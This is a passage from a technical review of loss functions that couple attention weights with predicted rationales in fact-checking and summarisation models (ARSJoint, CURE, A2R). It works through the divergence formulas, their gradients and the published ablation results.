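The top row is the one a user would want. Attention favours the two evidence sentences equally, and the rationale module selects exactly those two. It is also the most expensive row, costing more than a pair of accounts that spread themselves evenly and identify nothing. The loss reaches zero only when both accounts are certain and put everything on one sentence. (Softmax and sigmoid outputs approach 0 and 1 without reaching them, so in practice the loss gets close to zero.)

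### Attention has only one unit to share

The entropies account for 3.30 of the 5.90. Most of the remaining 2.60 comes from a difference in scale, since attention weights sum to 1 while the rationale outputs in the top row sum to 2.

Symmetric binary cross-entropy does not have this problem when both sides are independent yes/no probabilities. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (Büyükbaş, Aptoula and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as ARSJoint, averaged over images and classes, to train a network on the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself. An aerial photograph can contain buildings, trees and pavement at once, and both the network and its copy can give all three a probability near 1. Büyükbaş and colleagues stress that these outputs are not shares of a single distribution, and that methods that make classes compete lose their meaning when classes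 can occur together. ARSJoint's loss compares shares of a single distribution with independent probabilities.

No attention pattern can make up the difference. With the rationale outputs held at (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), the loss is lowest when attention is about (0.486, 0.486, 0.014, 0.014), and it is still 5.05. If the outputs for the two evidence sentences rise to 0.99 each, those sentences alone add at least 6.00 to the loss. The loss grows without limit as these two outputs approach 1, because D(α‖y) contains −(1 − α) ln(1 − y) and attention sums to 1, so 1 − α is at least one half for at least one of the two sentences. An abstract with one evidence sentence does not have this problem, since that sentence's attention can approach 1 too.

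Abstracts with no evidence create the opposite difficulty. Many of ARSJoint's training abstracts are irrelevant to the claim, and the printed formula does not restrict the term to those with evidence. A good rationale module should output something like 0.01 for every sentence of an irrelevant abstract. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that attention weights cannot all shrink together, even when nothing in the text deserves attention, because they must sum to 1. For four sentences, uniform attention gives the lowest loss, which is 5.83.

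The title also receives retrieval attention, so the model may be able to lower the loss by attending to it. If ARSJoint leaves the title's weight out of the loss, the model can put 0.99 of its attention on an irrelevant abstract's title and 0.0025 on each sentence, which cuts the loss from 5.83 to 0.34. Training would then reward attention to titles whether or not it helps retrieval. In an abstract with one evidence sentence, attention to the title instead raises the loss. If the title gets 0.2 and the evidence sentence 0.8, a rationale output of 0.99 for that sentence gives a loss of 1.17, even though the attention and the rationale output fully agree about which sentence matters. Rescaling the sentence weights to sum to 1 would remove both effects.

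One could also replace ARSJoint's softmax attention with sigmoid attention, which *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) describes. Sigmoid attention computes each weight separately, so raising one does not lower the others. Several sentences could then have weights near 1, and no sentence in an irrelevant abstract would need one. However, the weights would no longer form a distribution.

### The pull on correct rationale scores

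Since both accounts are trainable, the mismatch does not only move attention. It also changes the rationale outputs. Let s be the score that the sigmoid function turns into y. (ARSJoint uses a two-way softmax for each sentence, where the difference between the "evidence" and "not evidence" scores plays the part of s.)

The derivative of D(α‖y) with respect to y is (y − α) / (y(1 − y)), the standard result for binary cross-entropy, which *LAF-Based Evaluation and UTTL-Based Learning Strategies with MIATTs* (2026) also uses. The sigmoid's own slope is y(1 − y), so the derivative with respect to s is just y − α. The reversed cross-entropy, D(y‖α), is a straight line in y with slope −ln(α/(1 − α)). Multiplying that by the sigmoid's slope and adding gives

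∂ℓ/∂s = (y − α) − y(1 − y) ln(α/(1 − α))

For an evidence sentence with y = 0.9 and α = 0.4, the gradient of the coupling loss with respect to the rationale score is 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54. Because the gradient is positive, gradient descent lowers the score, even though it was right.

Nor does the pull stop once y has fallen to α. When α is below one half, the logarithm is negative and keeps pushing y down. Setting the gradient to zero gives the cheapest rationale output for each attention weight:

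| Attention weight α | Cheapest rationale output y |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.91 |

The loss is sometimes lower when attention and the predicted rationale disagree. If attention stays at 0.25 on all four sentences, the loss is 4.50 when the rationale outputs are also 0.25, but 4.18 when they are 0.13. Making the outputs more certain lowers the entropy term by more than it raises the divergence term.

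ARSJoint selects only the sentences whose output exceeds one half. In the table, the output that minimises the loss exceeds one half only when the attention does too, and at most one sentence in an abstract can have more than half of the attention. Minimising the coupling loss alone would therefore select at most one sentence per abstract.

It isn't left to itself, because the rationale module also learns from human labels. For a sentence that annotators marked as evidence, the supervised loss is −ln y, and its gradient with respect to s is y − 1, which raises the score. With the BioBERT model's weights of 12.0 for rationale selection and 1.9 for regularisation, the combined gradient at y = 0.9 and α = 0.4 is

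12.0 × (−0.10) + 1.9 × 0.54 = −0.18

and the score still rises. The two pressures balance at about y = 0.91, where the supervised loss alone would keep pushing y towards 1. On this reckoning the coupling takes away some confidence and changes no selection.

The margin depends on whether ARSJoint sums or averages the supervised loss over sentences, which the paper does not specify. The calculation assumes that it sums, as it does for the coupling loss. If it averages, a four-sentence abstract effectively has a rationale weight of 3, and the balance falls to 0.74. For a nine-sentence abstract with the same attention on the sentence, the balance falls to 0.59, not far from the threshold. The published results show no sign that the term suppressed evidence overall, since recall on Selection-Only rose slightly with both encoders. However, they do not separate abstracts with one evidence sentence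 from those with several, which is where the effect should appear.

Human labels also stop attention and the predicted rationale from collapsing onto a single sentence. Suppose both are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which gives a symmetric loss of 2.77. If both shift to (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), the loss drops to 2.69, so a small lead for one sentence tends to grow. That growth depends on the rationale outputs shifting too. When the supervised loss holds the rationale outputs for both evidence sentences at 0.9, the symmetric loss is lowest when attention is split evenly between them, and the lead disappears.

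### Agreement on a wrong sentence

The loss can be zero even when attention and the predicted rationale both put all their weight on the wrong sentence. If sentence 4 only describes the study's funding, the loss is still zero when both distributions are (0, 0, 0, 1). The formula contains no human label, and renumbering the sentences leaves its value unchanged. Removing the entropy terms wouldn't fix this, because KL, Jeffreys and JS are all zero for identical distributions.

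*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) proves a general version of this for several language models that extract facts from company filings. In the proof, each model's output is the true value plus an error common to all the models plus an error of its own. Subtracting one output from another cancels the true value and the common error, so only the individual errors show up as disagreement. Similarly, a loss on the disagreement between attention and rationale is unaffected by errors the two share.

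During training, the supervised rationale loss penalises choosing the wrong sentence even when the two modules agree. A rationale output of 0.99 on the funding sentence adds −ln 0.01 = 4.61 to the loss before weighting, and each evidence sentence left at 0.01 adds the same amount. A new abstract has no labels, so this penalty can't be computed. The retrieval and rationale modules read the same encoder, so a misleading sentence may well mislead both, and the coupling loss has trained them to respond alike. Before coupling, a user could treat a mismatch between the two as a reason to check the answer. Coupling weakens this warning because it makes mismatches rarer whether or not it makes errors rarer.

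### Comparing distributions on the same scale

Dividing each rationale output by their total removes the difference in scale. The outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) sum to 2 and become (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05), which one can compare directly with attention of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1):

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| KL(rationale‖attention) | 0.037 |
| KL(attention‖rationale) | 0.044 |
| Jeffreys divergence | 0.081 |
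| JS divergence | 0.010 |

The pair that had a loss of 5.90 under the printed formula now looks almost identical, although neither account has changed. The Jeffreys divergence was 2.60 between the yes/no distributions and is 0.081 between the normalised ones, so nearly all of the apparent disagreement came from the scale. The JS value is also consistent with the bound Nielsen gives, that JS is at most a quarter of Jeffreys.

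Normalising discards information about how much evidence the rationale module found. Outputs of (0.09, 0.09, 0.01, 0.01) become the same distribution as (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), although the module selects no sentences in the first case and two in the second. Outputs of 0.01 for every sentence in an irrelevant abstract become a uniform distribution, which would train attention to spread evenly over sentences that don't matter. A designer could avoid this by applying the loss only to abstracts with evidence.

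Normalising the loss also changes the gradient. When attention is (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05), both evidence outputs can stay at 0.9 because the divergence is already zero. The loss no longer rewards the model for choosing a single sentence or for being certain.

### What each direction penalises

The two KL values above are close because the two distributions are similar. The direction matters much more when one distribution misses something the other includes. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) gives the usual explanation for a student model that imitates a teacher. KL(teacher‖student) penalises the student for giving no probability to outcomes that are likely under the teacher, and KL(student‖teacher) penalises it for giving probability to outcomes that are unlikely under the teacher. Here the rationale is the teacher and attention is the student.

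Suppose the normalised rationale is (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01). A narrow attention pattern covers sentence 1 but not sentence 2, while a uniform one covers both but puts half its weight on sentences outside the rationale.

| Measure | Narrow attention (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | Uniform attention (0.25 each) |
|---|---|---|
| KL(rationale‖attention) | 1.57 | 0.60 |
| KL(attention‖rationale) | 0.62 | 1.27 |
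| Jeffreys divergence | 2.20 | 1.87 |
| JS divergence | 0.19 | 0.18 |

KL(rationale‖attention) penalises the missed sentence much more than the wasted weight, and KL(attention‖rationale) does the reverse. The two symmetric measures penalise both faults about equally.

The gradients show how quickly each loss would repair the narrow pattern. Write α for the attention on a sentence, q for its share of the normalised rationale and e for the score behind the attention. The derivations in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) carry over directly:

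∂KL(q‖α)/∂e = α − q

∂KL(α‖q)/∂e = α × (ln(α/q) − KL(α‖q))

For the missed sentence, with α = 0.01 and q = 0.49, the gradient of KL(rationale‖attention) is −0.48. The gradient of KL(attention‖rationale) is only −0.045, because it is multiplied by α, the small weight that needs to increase. *STEPS* (2026) states more generally that as the student's probability approaches zero, the upward pressure from KL(teacher‖student) approaches the teacher's probability, while the pressure from KL(student‖teacher) vanishes. Attention to a missed sentence therefore recovers quickly under KL(rationale‖attention) but hardly at all under KL(attention‖rationale).

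Jeffreys adds the two gradients, giving −0.53, so it recovers the missed sentence and still penalises attention outside the rationale. The JS gradient is only −0.017, and it is small for the same reason that JS has an upper limit. JS compares each distribution with their average, which Nielsen notes is always at least half of either one, so no ratio inside the logarithm can exceed 2.

A weak pull can be useful. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) works through a choice between two actions, where a reference policy picks the better action only 2 per cent of the time. A new policy that must stay close to the reference picks the better action 6.3 per cent of the time under KL(new‖reference) and 90.5 per cent under JS. In a coupling loss, the better action corresponds to a sentence that retrieval needs but the rationale leaves out, such as the background sentence that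 names vitamin D and flu. JS would leave attention freer to stay on that sentence. That is good if the designer wants attention to reveal what retrieval used, but not if they want it to match the rationale.

The direction of the KL divergence also affects how concentrated attention becomes. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) explains why KL(student‖teacher) should make the student sharper than its teacher: the student can settle on some of the likely options and ignore others. The tendency can reverse when the teacher's distribution is very flat. This effect of the divergence is separate from the direct reward for certainty in ARSJoint's formula. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) includes both directions among its losses for training attention on human rationales.

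### Moving both accounts or only one

Minimising either KL divergence changes both attention and the rationale, because both depend on trainable parameters. KL(rationale‖attention) pushes attention to cover everything the rationale gives high weight, and pushes the rationale to avoid anything attention gives little weight. Reversing the arguments swaps these pressures. A symmetric loss applies both pressures to both attention and the rationale.

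*R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows this working well in a different setting. It passes each input through a network twice, with different internal units randomly switched off, and penalises the average of the two KL divergences between the predictions. Gradients flow through both passes. BERT's average score on eight language tasks rose from 82.85 to 84.06. *Self-Knowledge Distillation via Dropout* (2022) uses a similar design for images, and finds that the gradients from the two directions differ markedly and that using both gives the best accuracy. These results concern accuracy, not explanations, and in each case the two distributions range over the same labels. In R-Drop, each pass also has its own loss against the correct label, so both are penalised if they agree on a wrong answer. ARSJoint's attention has no sentence labels of its own and is shaped only by the coupling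 loss and whatever helps retrieval.

The alternative is to stop the gradient on one side, treating that side as a constant when computing the update. *Hierarchical Consistent Contrastive Learning for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition with Growing Augmentations* (2022) does this with two altered versions of the same recorded movement. It moves only the heavily altered version, towards the lightly altered one, which is the more reliable target. In ARSJoint, the rationale outputs would be the natural target because they are trained on human labels, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe stopping the gradient on either side.

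Holding the rationale outputs constant in the coupling loss would remove the gradient of 0.54 that lowered a correct score. The rationale's entropy would also stop affecting the gradient. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) shows that cross-entropy and KL divergence have the same gradient when the target is constant, since they differ only by the target's entropy. This applies to D(y‖α), where the rationale is the target. But D(α‖y) contains the entropy of the attention, which can still change, so the symmetric formula would still reward concentrated attention.

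Dropping D(α‖y) as well leaves a one-way loss close to the usual method for human rationales. *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019) gives each of the d words in a human rationale a target weight of 1/d and every other word zero, then minimises KL(target‖attention). Two evidence sentences get 0.5 each, which attention can match exactly. Human marks don't change during training, so this loss needs no stop-gradient. A version for predicted rationales would normalise the rationale module's outputs, hold them constant and minimise the same loss. Attention would then copy the module's mistakes, but mistakes in attention could no longer spread to the module.

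Even so, the separation would be incomplete in ARSJoint because the modules share an encoder. An update that changes the encoder to improve the attention also changes the sentence vectors that the rationale module uses. The stop would be a useful experiment because it would block only the direct route. If the BioBERT model kept its improvement with the rationale side held constant, that improvement would have to come through the attention and the shared encoder, not from the loss acting directly on the rationale scores.

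## CURE: matching word-level and sentence-level evidence with Jensen–Shannon divergence

ARSJoint's regularisation term compares attention and rationale outputs on different scales, without removing their entropies. CURE, a later fact-checking system, uses a true Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between two distributions over the same sentences. Si, Zhu and Zhou (2023) designed it, in *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification*, to explain a verdict by marking both the sentences and the individual words that support it. The JS term couples these two predicted rationales. Both are learned masks that select what stays in the input. Because neither is an attention distribution, the results are only indirect evidence about attention. They are still relevant because Si and colleagues removed the coupling loss by itself and measured what changed on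 three datasets.

### A frozen verdict model and two explainers

Multi-hop fact verification checks a claim by combining several pieces of evidence. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) contains claims that need facts from up to four Wikipedia articles. One claim states that an unnamed organism and Panax are both plant genera, and that the gulf named after the organism is part of the Port McArthur wetlands. Of the five sentences supplied with it, one places the wetlands on the Gulf of Carpentaria, one describes Panax as a genus and one describes the palm genus Carpentaria. Si and colleagues call the other two, about nearby islands and rivers, noise evidence. VMASK, an earlier word-marking method, picked words from all five.

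CURE's verdict model reads each evidence sentence together with the claim, passes information between sentences and combines the results into a label. Si and colleagues train this model first and then freeze its parameters. Two small networks, the explainers, read its internal vectors. One scores every token (a word or part of a word) in the evidence, and the other scores every sentence. Scores above a threshold become 1 and the rest become 0, giving a token mask and a sentence mask. A token stays in the input only if its own mask value and its sentence's are both 1. The frozen model then reads the remaining tokens.

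CURE builds on DiffMask, which De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues introduced in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020). DiffMask trains an explainer to remove as many tokens as possible while keeping a model's output close to the original. CURE adds the sentence explainer and trains both explainers on five losses. The loss weights below are for HoVer, LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop, in that order. The last two datasets contain political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

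| Loss | What it penalises | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Distance between the frozen model's raw output scores on the full and the masked input | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Consistency | JS divergence between the token scores, summed per sentence, and the sentence scores | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Salience-sentence | Mismatch between the sentence mask and the sentences that people marked | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Salience-token | KL divergence between the token scores and those of a gradient-based attribution method | 0.15 / 0.1 / 0.15 |
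| Sparsity | Sum of all token scores | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.45 |

Because CURE freezes the verdict model, training can change the explanation but not the decision process. In ARSJoint, by contrast, it is unclear whether coupling changed the decision process or only the attention. Freezing also means that coupling cannot make CURE's verdict model rely on better evidence.

### From token scores to a distribution over sentences

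Write tᵢⱼ for the score of token j in sentence i, and sᵢ for the score of the sentence itself. CURE adds up the token scores in each sentence and applies a softmax across sentences. It applies another softmax to the sentence scores:

Tᵢ = exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Σⱼ tₖⱼ)

Sᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The loss is the JS divergence between T and S. Both sum to 1 over the same sentences, so the loss avoids ARSJoint's sum-to-one mismatch. It is zero whenever T and S are equal, however spread out they are, so it does not separately reward certainty.

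However, the softmaxes receive very different inputs. *Denoising Rationalization for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Multi-granular Explainer* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that keeps the JS term unchanged, defines each score as the expected value of its mask, which lies between 0 and 1. One sentence's share of S can therefore be at most e (about 2.7) times another's. Token sums can differ by much more, since a sentence of 30 tokens can reach 30.

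Suppose that the sentence explainer is certain about the Carpentaria claim and gives the five sentences scores of 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. S is then (0.27, 0.10, 0.27, 0.27, 0.10). Neither paper reports values for the JS term, but the printed formula gives the following for some possible token sums:

| Token scores summed per sentence | T | JS term |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 10, 10, 0 | (0.33, 0.00, 0.33, 0.33, 0.00) | 0.074 |
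| 12, 0, 8, 5, 0 | (0.98, 0.00, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00) | 0.332 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.025 |
| 10, 9, 10, 10, 9 | (0.27, 0.10, 0.27, 0.27, 0.10) | 0 |

The first row is the outcome Si and colleagues want, with ten tokens from each evidence sentence and none from the noise, yet its loss is higher than when ten tokens are taken from every sentence. The loss is zero only when the token sums differ by exactly as much as the sentence scores, a difference of at most one token. The second row also takes tokens only from evidence sentences, but it has the highest loss because the softmax turns a lead of four tokens into a share more than fifty times as large. Averaging the token scores in each sentence, instead of summing them, would give both softmaxes inputs between 0 and 1.

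A softmax's output also stays the same when the same constant is added to all its inputs. If every sentence scores 0.9, or every sentence scores 0.1, the softmax gives uniform shares, although a threshold of one half would keep every sentence in the first case and none in the second. The JS term therefore compares how the two explainers distribute their scores, while the other losses determine how much they keep.

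### The ablation on three datasets

Si and colleagues measure consistency by comparing the share of tokens kept inside rationale sentences, R, with the share kept in the other sentences, N:

consistency = 1 − N/R

A value of 1 means that every kept token comes from a rationale sentence, and 0 means that the explainer keeps the same share of tokens everywhere. The fidelity error is the fidelity loss that training minimises, so lower is better. The consistency metric closely tracks what the JS term is meant to optimise. Good scores on either metric therefore show mainly that the optimisation worked.

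The ablation drops the JS term and keeps the other four losses. This is a cleaner comparison than ARSJoint's, where a new search also changed the other loss weights.

| Dataset | JS term | R | N | Consistency | Fidelity error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-PLUS | yes | 0.3287 | 0.1577 | 0.5202 | 0.2675 | 0.8210 |
| LIAR-PLUS | no | 0.2488 | 0.1831 | 0.2641 | 0.2642 | 0.8132 |
| HoVer | yes | 0.6986 | 0.1777 | 0.7456 | 0.2287 | 0.7698 |
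| HoVer | no | 0.5837 | 0.1529 | 0.7381 | 0.2405 | 0.7585 |
| PolitiHop | yes | 0.5515 | 0.3258 | 0.4092 | 0.3204 | 0.6950 |
| PolitiHop | no | 0.6168 | 0.3864 | 0.3735 | 0.2984 | 0.6525 |

Removing the term lowers consistency on all three datasets, by half on LIAR-PLUS but by only 0.0075 on HoVer. The fidelity error gets worse only on HoVer and improves slightly on LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop, although Si and colleagues write that both fidelity and consistency fall on all three.

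The Jensen–Shannon term has its intended effect only on LIAR-PLUS, where it has twice the weight. There, it makes the explainer keep more tokens in the rationale sentences and fewer elsewhere. On HoVer, the explainer keeps more tokens in both places, which could by itself explain the better fidelity and accuracy, since the masked text is closer to the original. On PolitiHop, it keeps fewer tokens in both.

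The accuracies differ between rows even though the verdict model is frozen, because they measure its verdicts on masked input. On the full input, it scores 0.8314 on LIAR-PLUS, 0.8003 on HoVer and 0.7163 on PolitiHop. The rows differ by 6 of 771 claims on LIAR-PLUS, 45 of 4,000 on HoVer and 6 of 141 on PolitiHop. Each configuration has a single score, so the run-to-run variation is unknown.

PolitiHop is a weak test for another reason. In *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*, Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020) found that answering "false" to all 141 claims gives an accuracy of 69.5 per cent, exactly CURE's score. Macro F1, which counts each label equally, is 0.27 for that constant answer, 0.32 for CURE and 0.36 for CURE without the JS term. If the masked model predicts the same label for most claims, the tokens left unmasked explain little about its predictions.

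CURE's scores in the table measure what this field usually calls plausibility, because they compare the predicted tokens with sentences that people marked. The rows without the JS term appear to do the same. Si and colleagues also measure consistency itself, by scoring the predicted tokens against the predicted sentences, and get 0.6301 on LIAR-PLUS, 0.9522 on HoVer and 0.8704 on PolitiHop. They give these figures only for the full system, so the ablation does not show how much less the two masks agree without the JS term.

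Si and colleagues (2024) describe how the JS term could improve agreement with people. The sentence explainer learns from human labels and, through the JS term, guides the token explainer, which has no labels of its own. Removing the human-label loss while keeping the JS term lowered consistency to 0.3968 on LIAR-PLUS, 0.4978 on HoVer and 0.1479 on PolitiHop. On HoVer and PolitiHop, this drop was much larger than the one caused by removing the JS term. Agreement between the explainers apparently helps less when neither has learnt from people which sentences matter.

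The printed loss should favour keeping at most one more token in a rationale sentence than in a noise sentence, but CURE keeps roughly four more, given that evidence sentences in LIAR-PLUS average about 23 tokens. Without the JS term, the difference is about one and a half tokens. Perhaps the code scales the scores differently, or the term helps early in training, before the token sums have grown far apart.

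### What the sentence explainer gives up

The 2024 follow-up repeats the ablation figures and renames the consistency metric "noiselessness". It also adds a comparison that the first paper lacked, of the predicted sentences with human rationales:

| Dataset | F1 with JS term | F1 without | Recall with JS term | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-PLUS | 0.6789 | 0.6935 | 0.6329 | 0.6627 |
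| HoVer | 0.9376 | 0.9383 | 0.9877 | 0.9892 |
| PolitiHop | 0.6947 | 0.7121 | 0.8403 | 0.8811 |

The sentence explainer does slightly better on all three datasets without the coupling. In 2023, Si and colleagues expected a good rationale at one level to help the other, but in 2024 they call the term a trade-off between the two. The drops in performance are small, but they are what one would expect from a symmetric loss when only the sentences have human labels, because it makes the sentence scores less accurate by pulling them towards the token scores. Treating the sentence scores as constants inside the JS term should protect them while still guiding the tokens, though Si and colleagues do not describe trying this.

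They also asked three annotators to mark individual tokens for 150 HoVer claims. CURE's tokens matched these marks with an F1 of 0.6747, against 0.5422 for LIME, the best of four other methods. The annotators' instructions, printed in the follow-up, identified the evidence sentences and asked them to concentrate on those. This gave CURE an advantage, because it had trained on labels of the same kind and LIME had not. No version of this test leaves out the JS term, so it is unknown how much of the lead comes from the coupling.

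### Whether the masks are faithful

Masks have one advantage over attention, because a sentence with a low attention weight can still influence the decision through the encoder. CURE removes the unselected tokens and runs the model again, and it can also mask them at every layer. If the verdict depended on a removed token, the output would probably change and the fidelity loss would rise, so the training objective includes a form of the sufficiency test.

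Passing that test is not enough, because an input that can be dropped may still have been used. De Cao and colleagues describe this as a hindsight bias in erasure methods. They trained a small network to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. Searching for the smallest input that preserves the answer leaves a single 8, although the network must have counted both digits. Because they knew how this network worked, they could compare each method's importance scores with the correct ones. The JS divergence from the correct scores was 0.27 for exact erasure and 0.00 for DiffMask, which predicts its masks from the model's internal vectors. In CURE, JS instead measures the distance between two trained outputs, both of which can be wrong.

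CURE's use of human labels can conflict with faithfulness. If the frozen model had actually relied on the sentence about islands near the Gulf of Carpentaria, a faithful token mask would keep words from that sentence, and the JS term would penalise the mask for disagreeing with a sentence explainer trained to reject that sentence. Si and colleagues argue that a reasonable fact-checking model should disregard noise evidence. That is a sensible standard for the model, but an explanation should reveal when the model fails to meet it. De Cao and colleagues avoid evaluating against human labels because they want to find a model's deficiencies, which are usually cases where it behaves unlike people. Fidelity was slightly better without the JS term on two datasets, which would fit such a conflict, but the differences are too small to establish one.

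Later work has largely accepted CURE's rationales without testing them. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (Zhu, Si and colleagues, 2023) treats them as the causal features of an example. It creates new training data by replacing or swapping names, dates and numbers among the selected tokens, and keeps an edited example only if a separately trained model now predicts "refutes". This filter improves the data but removes the cases where changing the selected words made no difference. Comparing how often edits to selected and unselected words passed the filter would have given some evidence about whether the selection matters.

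*Fact in Fragments* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses CURE as a baseline for a system that has GPT-3.5 split a claim into simpler facts and check them in turn. It reports 78.87 per cent accuracy on HoVer, against 76.98 for CURE. The comparison does not retest the JS term, and it again uses CURE's score on masked input, although CURE's verdict model had scored 80.03 on the full text.

### An earlier loss on actual attention

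A summarisation model from 2018 couples word-level and sentence-level accounts in a similar way, but its word-level account consists of real attention weights. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Model for Extractive and Abstractive Summarization using Inconsistency Loss*, combine an extractor, which gives each sentence n a probability βₙ of belonging in the summary, with a generator that attends to the article's words as it writes. For each word it writes, the loss takes the set K of the three most attended words and computes

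−log( ⅓ Σ_{m∈K} αₘ β_{n(m)} )

where αₘ is the attention on word m and n(m) is the sentence that contains it. The loss is low when the most attended words lie in sentences that the extractor favours. It is not a divergence, and it never falls below ln 3, about 1.10, because the three attention weights cannot sum to more than 1. Like ARSJoint's formula, it also rewards concentrated attention. Hsu and colleagues note this risk and rely on the model's other losses to prevent a collapse. They had to give the extractor's own loss five times the weight, because the extractor otherwise tended to ignore it.

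To measure the effect, they counted how often the most attended word lay in a sentence with a below-average probability. The rate fell from 19.8 to 4.2 per cent. As with CURE, the metric closely resembles the loss. The summaries improved modestly, with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rising from 40.19 to 40.68. The extracted sentences' ROUGE-1 recall rose more, from 72.97 to 78.40. Some of that gain may come from selecting more sentences, since the loss raises sentence probabilities and recall does not penalise extra sentences.

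Attention has a more direct role in this model than in ARSJoint. The generator can copy words from the article, and the chance of copying a word is proportional to its attention multiplied by its sentence's probability. Attention and sentence probabilities are therefore part of the decision to copy a word. Hsu and colleagues did not test whether coupling the two made either a better explanation of the words that the model generates without copying.

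## A2R: one set of scores used as both attention and selection probability

ARSJoint and CURE each produce two sets of scores and penalise the difference between them. A2R ("attention-to-rationale") uses a single set as attention weights in one part of the model and as selection probabilities in another. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* to solve a training problem in classifiers that choose their own evidence. Its coupling loss compares two label predictions, one computed from the attention and one from the selected text. A2R learns its rationales without human marks, so its results are direct evidence about coupling with predicted rationales.

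### Selective rationalisation

Selective rationalisation splits a classifier into a generator, which reads the whole text and selects part of it, and a predictor, which predicts the label from that part alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the design in 2016, in a system known as RNP. The two networks learn together from class labels alone, whereas CURE's explainers learn to describe a frozen model.

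For a text X of T sentences, the generator computes selection probabilities π₁ to π_T and uses them to draw a mask M of zeros and ones. The predictor receives M⊙X, the text with every unselected sentence set to zero. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the predictor's output and the correct label, usually with extra terms that keep the selection short and continuous. The mask acts on the input, so an unselected sentence cannot influence the predictor through its neighbours' vectors, as it can in ARSJoint.

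Training is difficult because each network depends on the other to learn. The generator's only feedback on its selections is the predictor's loss, and the predictor is trained only on what the generator selects.

### How the two networks lock each other in

Take a beer review with two sentences and a label for how good the aroma is. Sentence 1 describes the aroma, and sentence 2 gives an overall opinion, which is a weaker clue. Yu and colleagues give these example payoffs, which are negative losses and the same for both networks:

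| | Predictor fits sentence 1 | Predictor fits sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The best outcome is the top left. Suppose that early in training the generator happens to select sentence 2 and the predictor adapts to it, giving a payoff of −2. If the generator alone switches to sentence 1, the payoff drops to −10, because the predictor has never learnt to use such sentences. If the predictor alone switches, it drops to −20. Neither network gains by switching alone, so both stay with the worse sentence. Yu and colleagues call this interlocking.

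They trace the problem to the shape of the training objective. Let L*(π) be the loss once the predictor has fully adapted to the selection probabilities π. Their first theorem is that L* is concave in π. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is the average of its losses on the individual sentences, weighted by π, so it is linear in π. L* is the minimum of these linear functions at each π, and the minimum of a set of linear functions is always concave.

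With the payoffs above, if the generator selects sentence 1 with probability π₁, the predictor that fits sentence 1 has an expected loss of 20 − 19π₁, and the one that fits sentence 2 has 2 + 8π₁. As π₁ increases from 0 to 1, the lower of the two losses rises from 2 to 7.3 at π₁ = ⅔, then falls to 1. A generator that selects sentence 1 less than two-thirds of the time can therefore reduce its loss by selecting it even less. A predictor that handled both sentences fairly well would flatten this peak and might remove it, so concavity makes traps at the corners easy to create but does not guarantee them.

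### Why soft attention is easier to train

Soft attention gives the predictor every sentence, scaled by a weight. Let L*ₐ(α) be the loss once the predictor has adapted to the attention weights α. The second theorem states that L*ₐ is convex in α, so that it has no inferior local minima, under three assumptions:

1. For every fixed predictor, the loss is μ-strongly convex in α, which means that it curves upwards at least as sharply as a quadratic with curvature μ.
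2. Using a predictor adapted to other weights α′ adds at most (l/2) · E[‖α(X) − α′(X)‖]² to the loss.
3. μ is at least as large as l.

Attention averages the inputs before they reach the predictor, rather than averaging the losses of separate choices as selection does. The convexity of the cross-entropy can then outweigh the concavity that comes from a specialised predictor.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may be impossible to verify in practice. The second also requires a predictor of limited capacity. They therefore prove convexity for a special case in which the predictor is powerful enough to reach the lowest possible loss and no two sentence vectors point in the same direction. Such a predictor can identify a sentence from its vector's direction whatever its weight, so every attention pattern without a zero has the same loss, a consequence they do not discuss.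 The objective in this case has no suboptimal local minima, but it also does not push the generator towards the aroma sentence.

The attention pattern with the lowest loss can still be a poor explanation, even though the loss is convex. The loss is usually lowest when attention is split between the two sentences, because the predictor then has information from both. In the paper's illustration, it is lowest when the less informative sentence has the larger weight. At the corners, where one sentence has all the weight, selection and attention have the same loss if their predictors are alike. Yu and colleagues wanted an objective between selection and attention, convex enough to avoid the trap and close enough to selection to have its minimum at the better sentence.

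### Two predictors and a Jensen–Shannon term

A2R's generator outputs one attention distribution α, which two predictors use. The attention predictor encodes the whole text and weights the resulting vectors by α. The hard-selection predictor encodes only the selected text. In the theory, the selection is a random draw from α, but the implementation keeps the highest-scoring words or sentences, up to a preset percentage.

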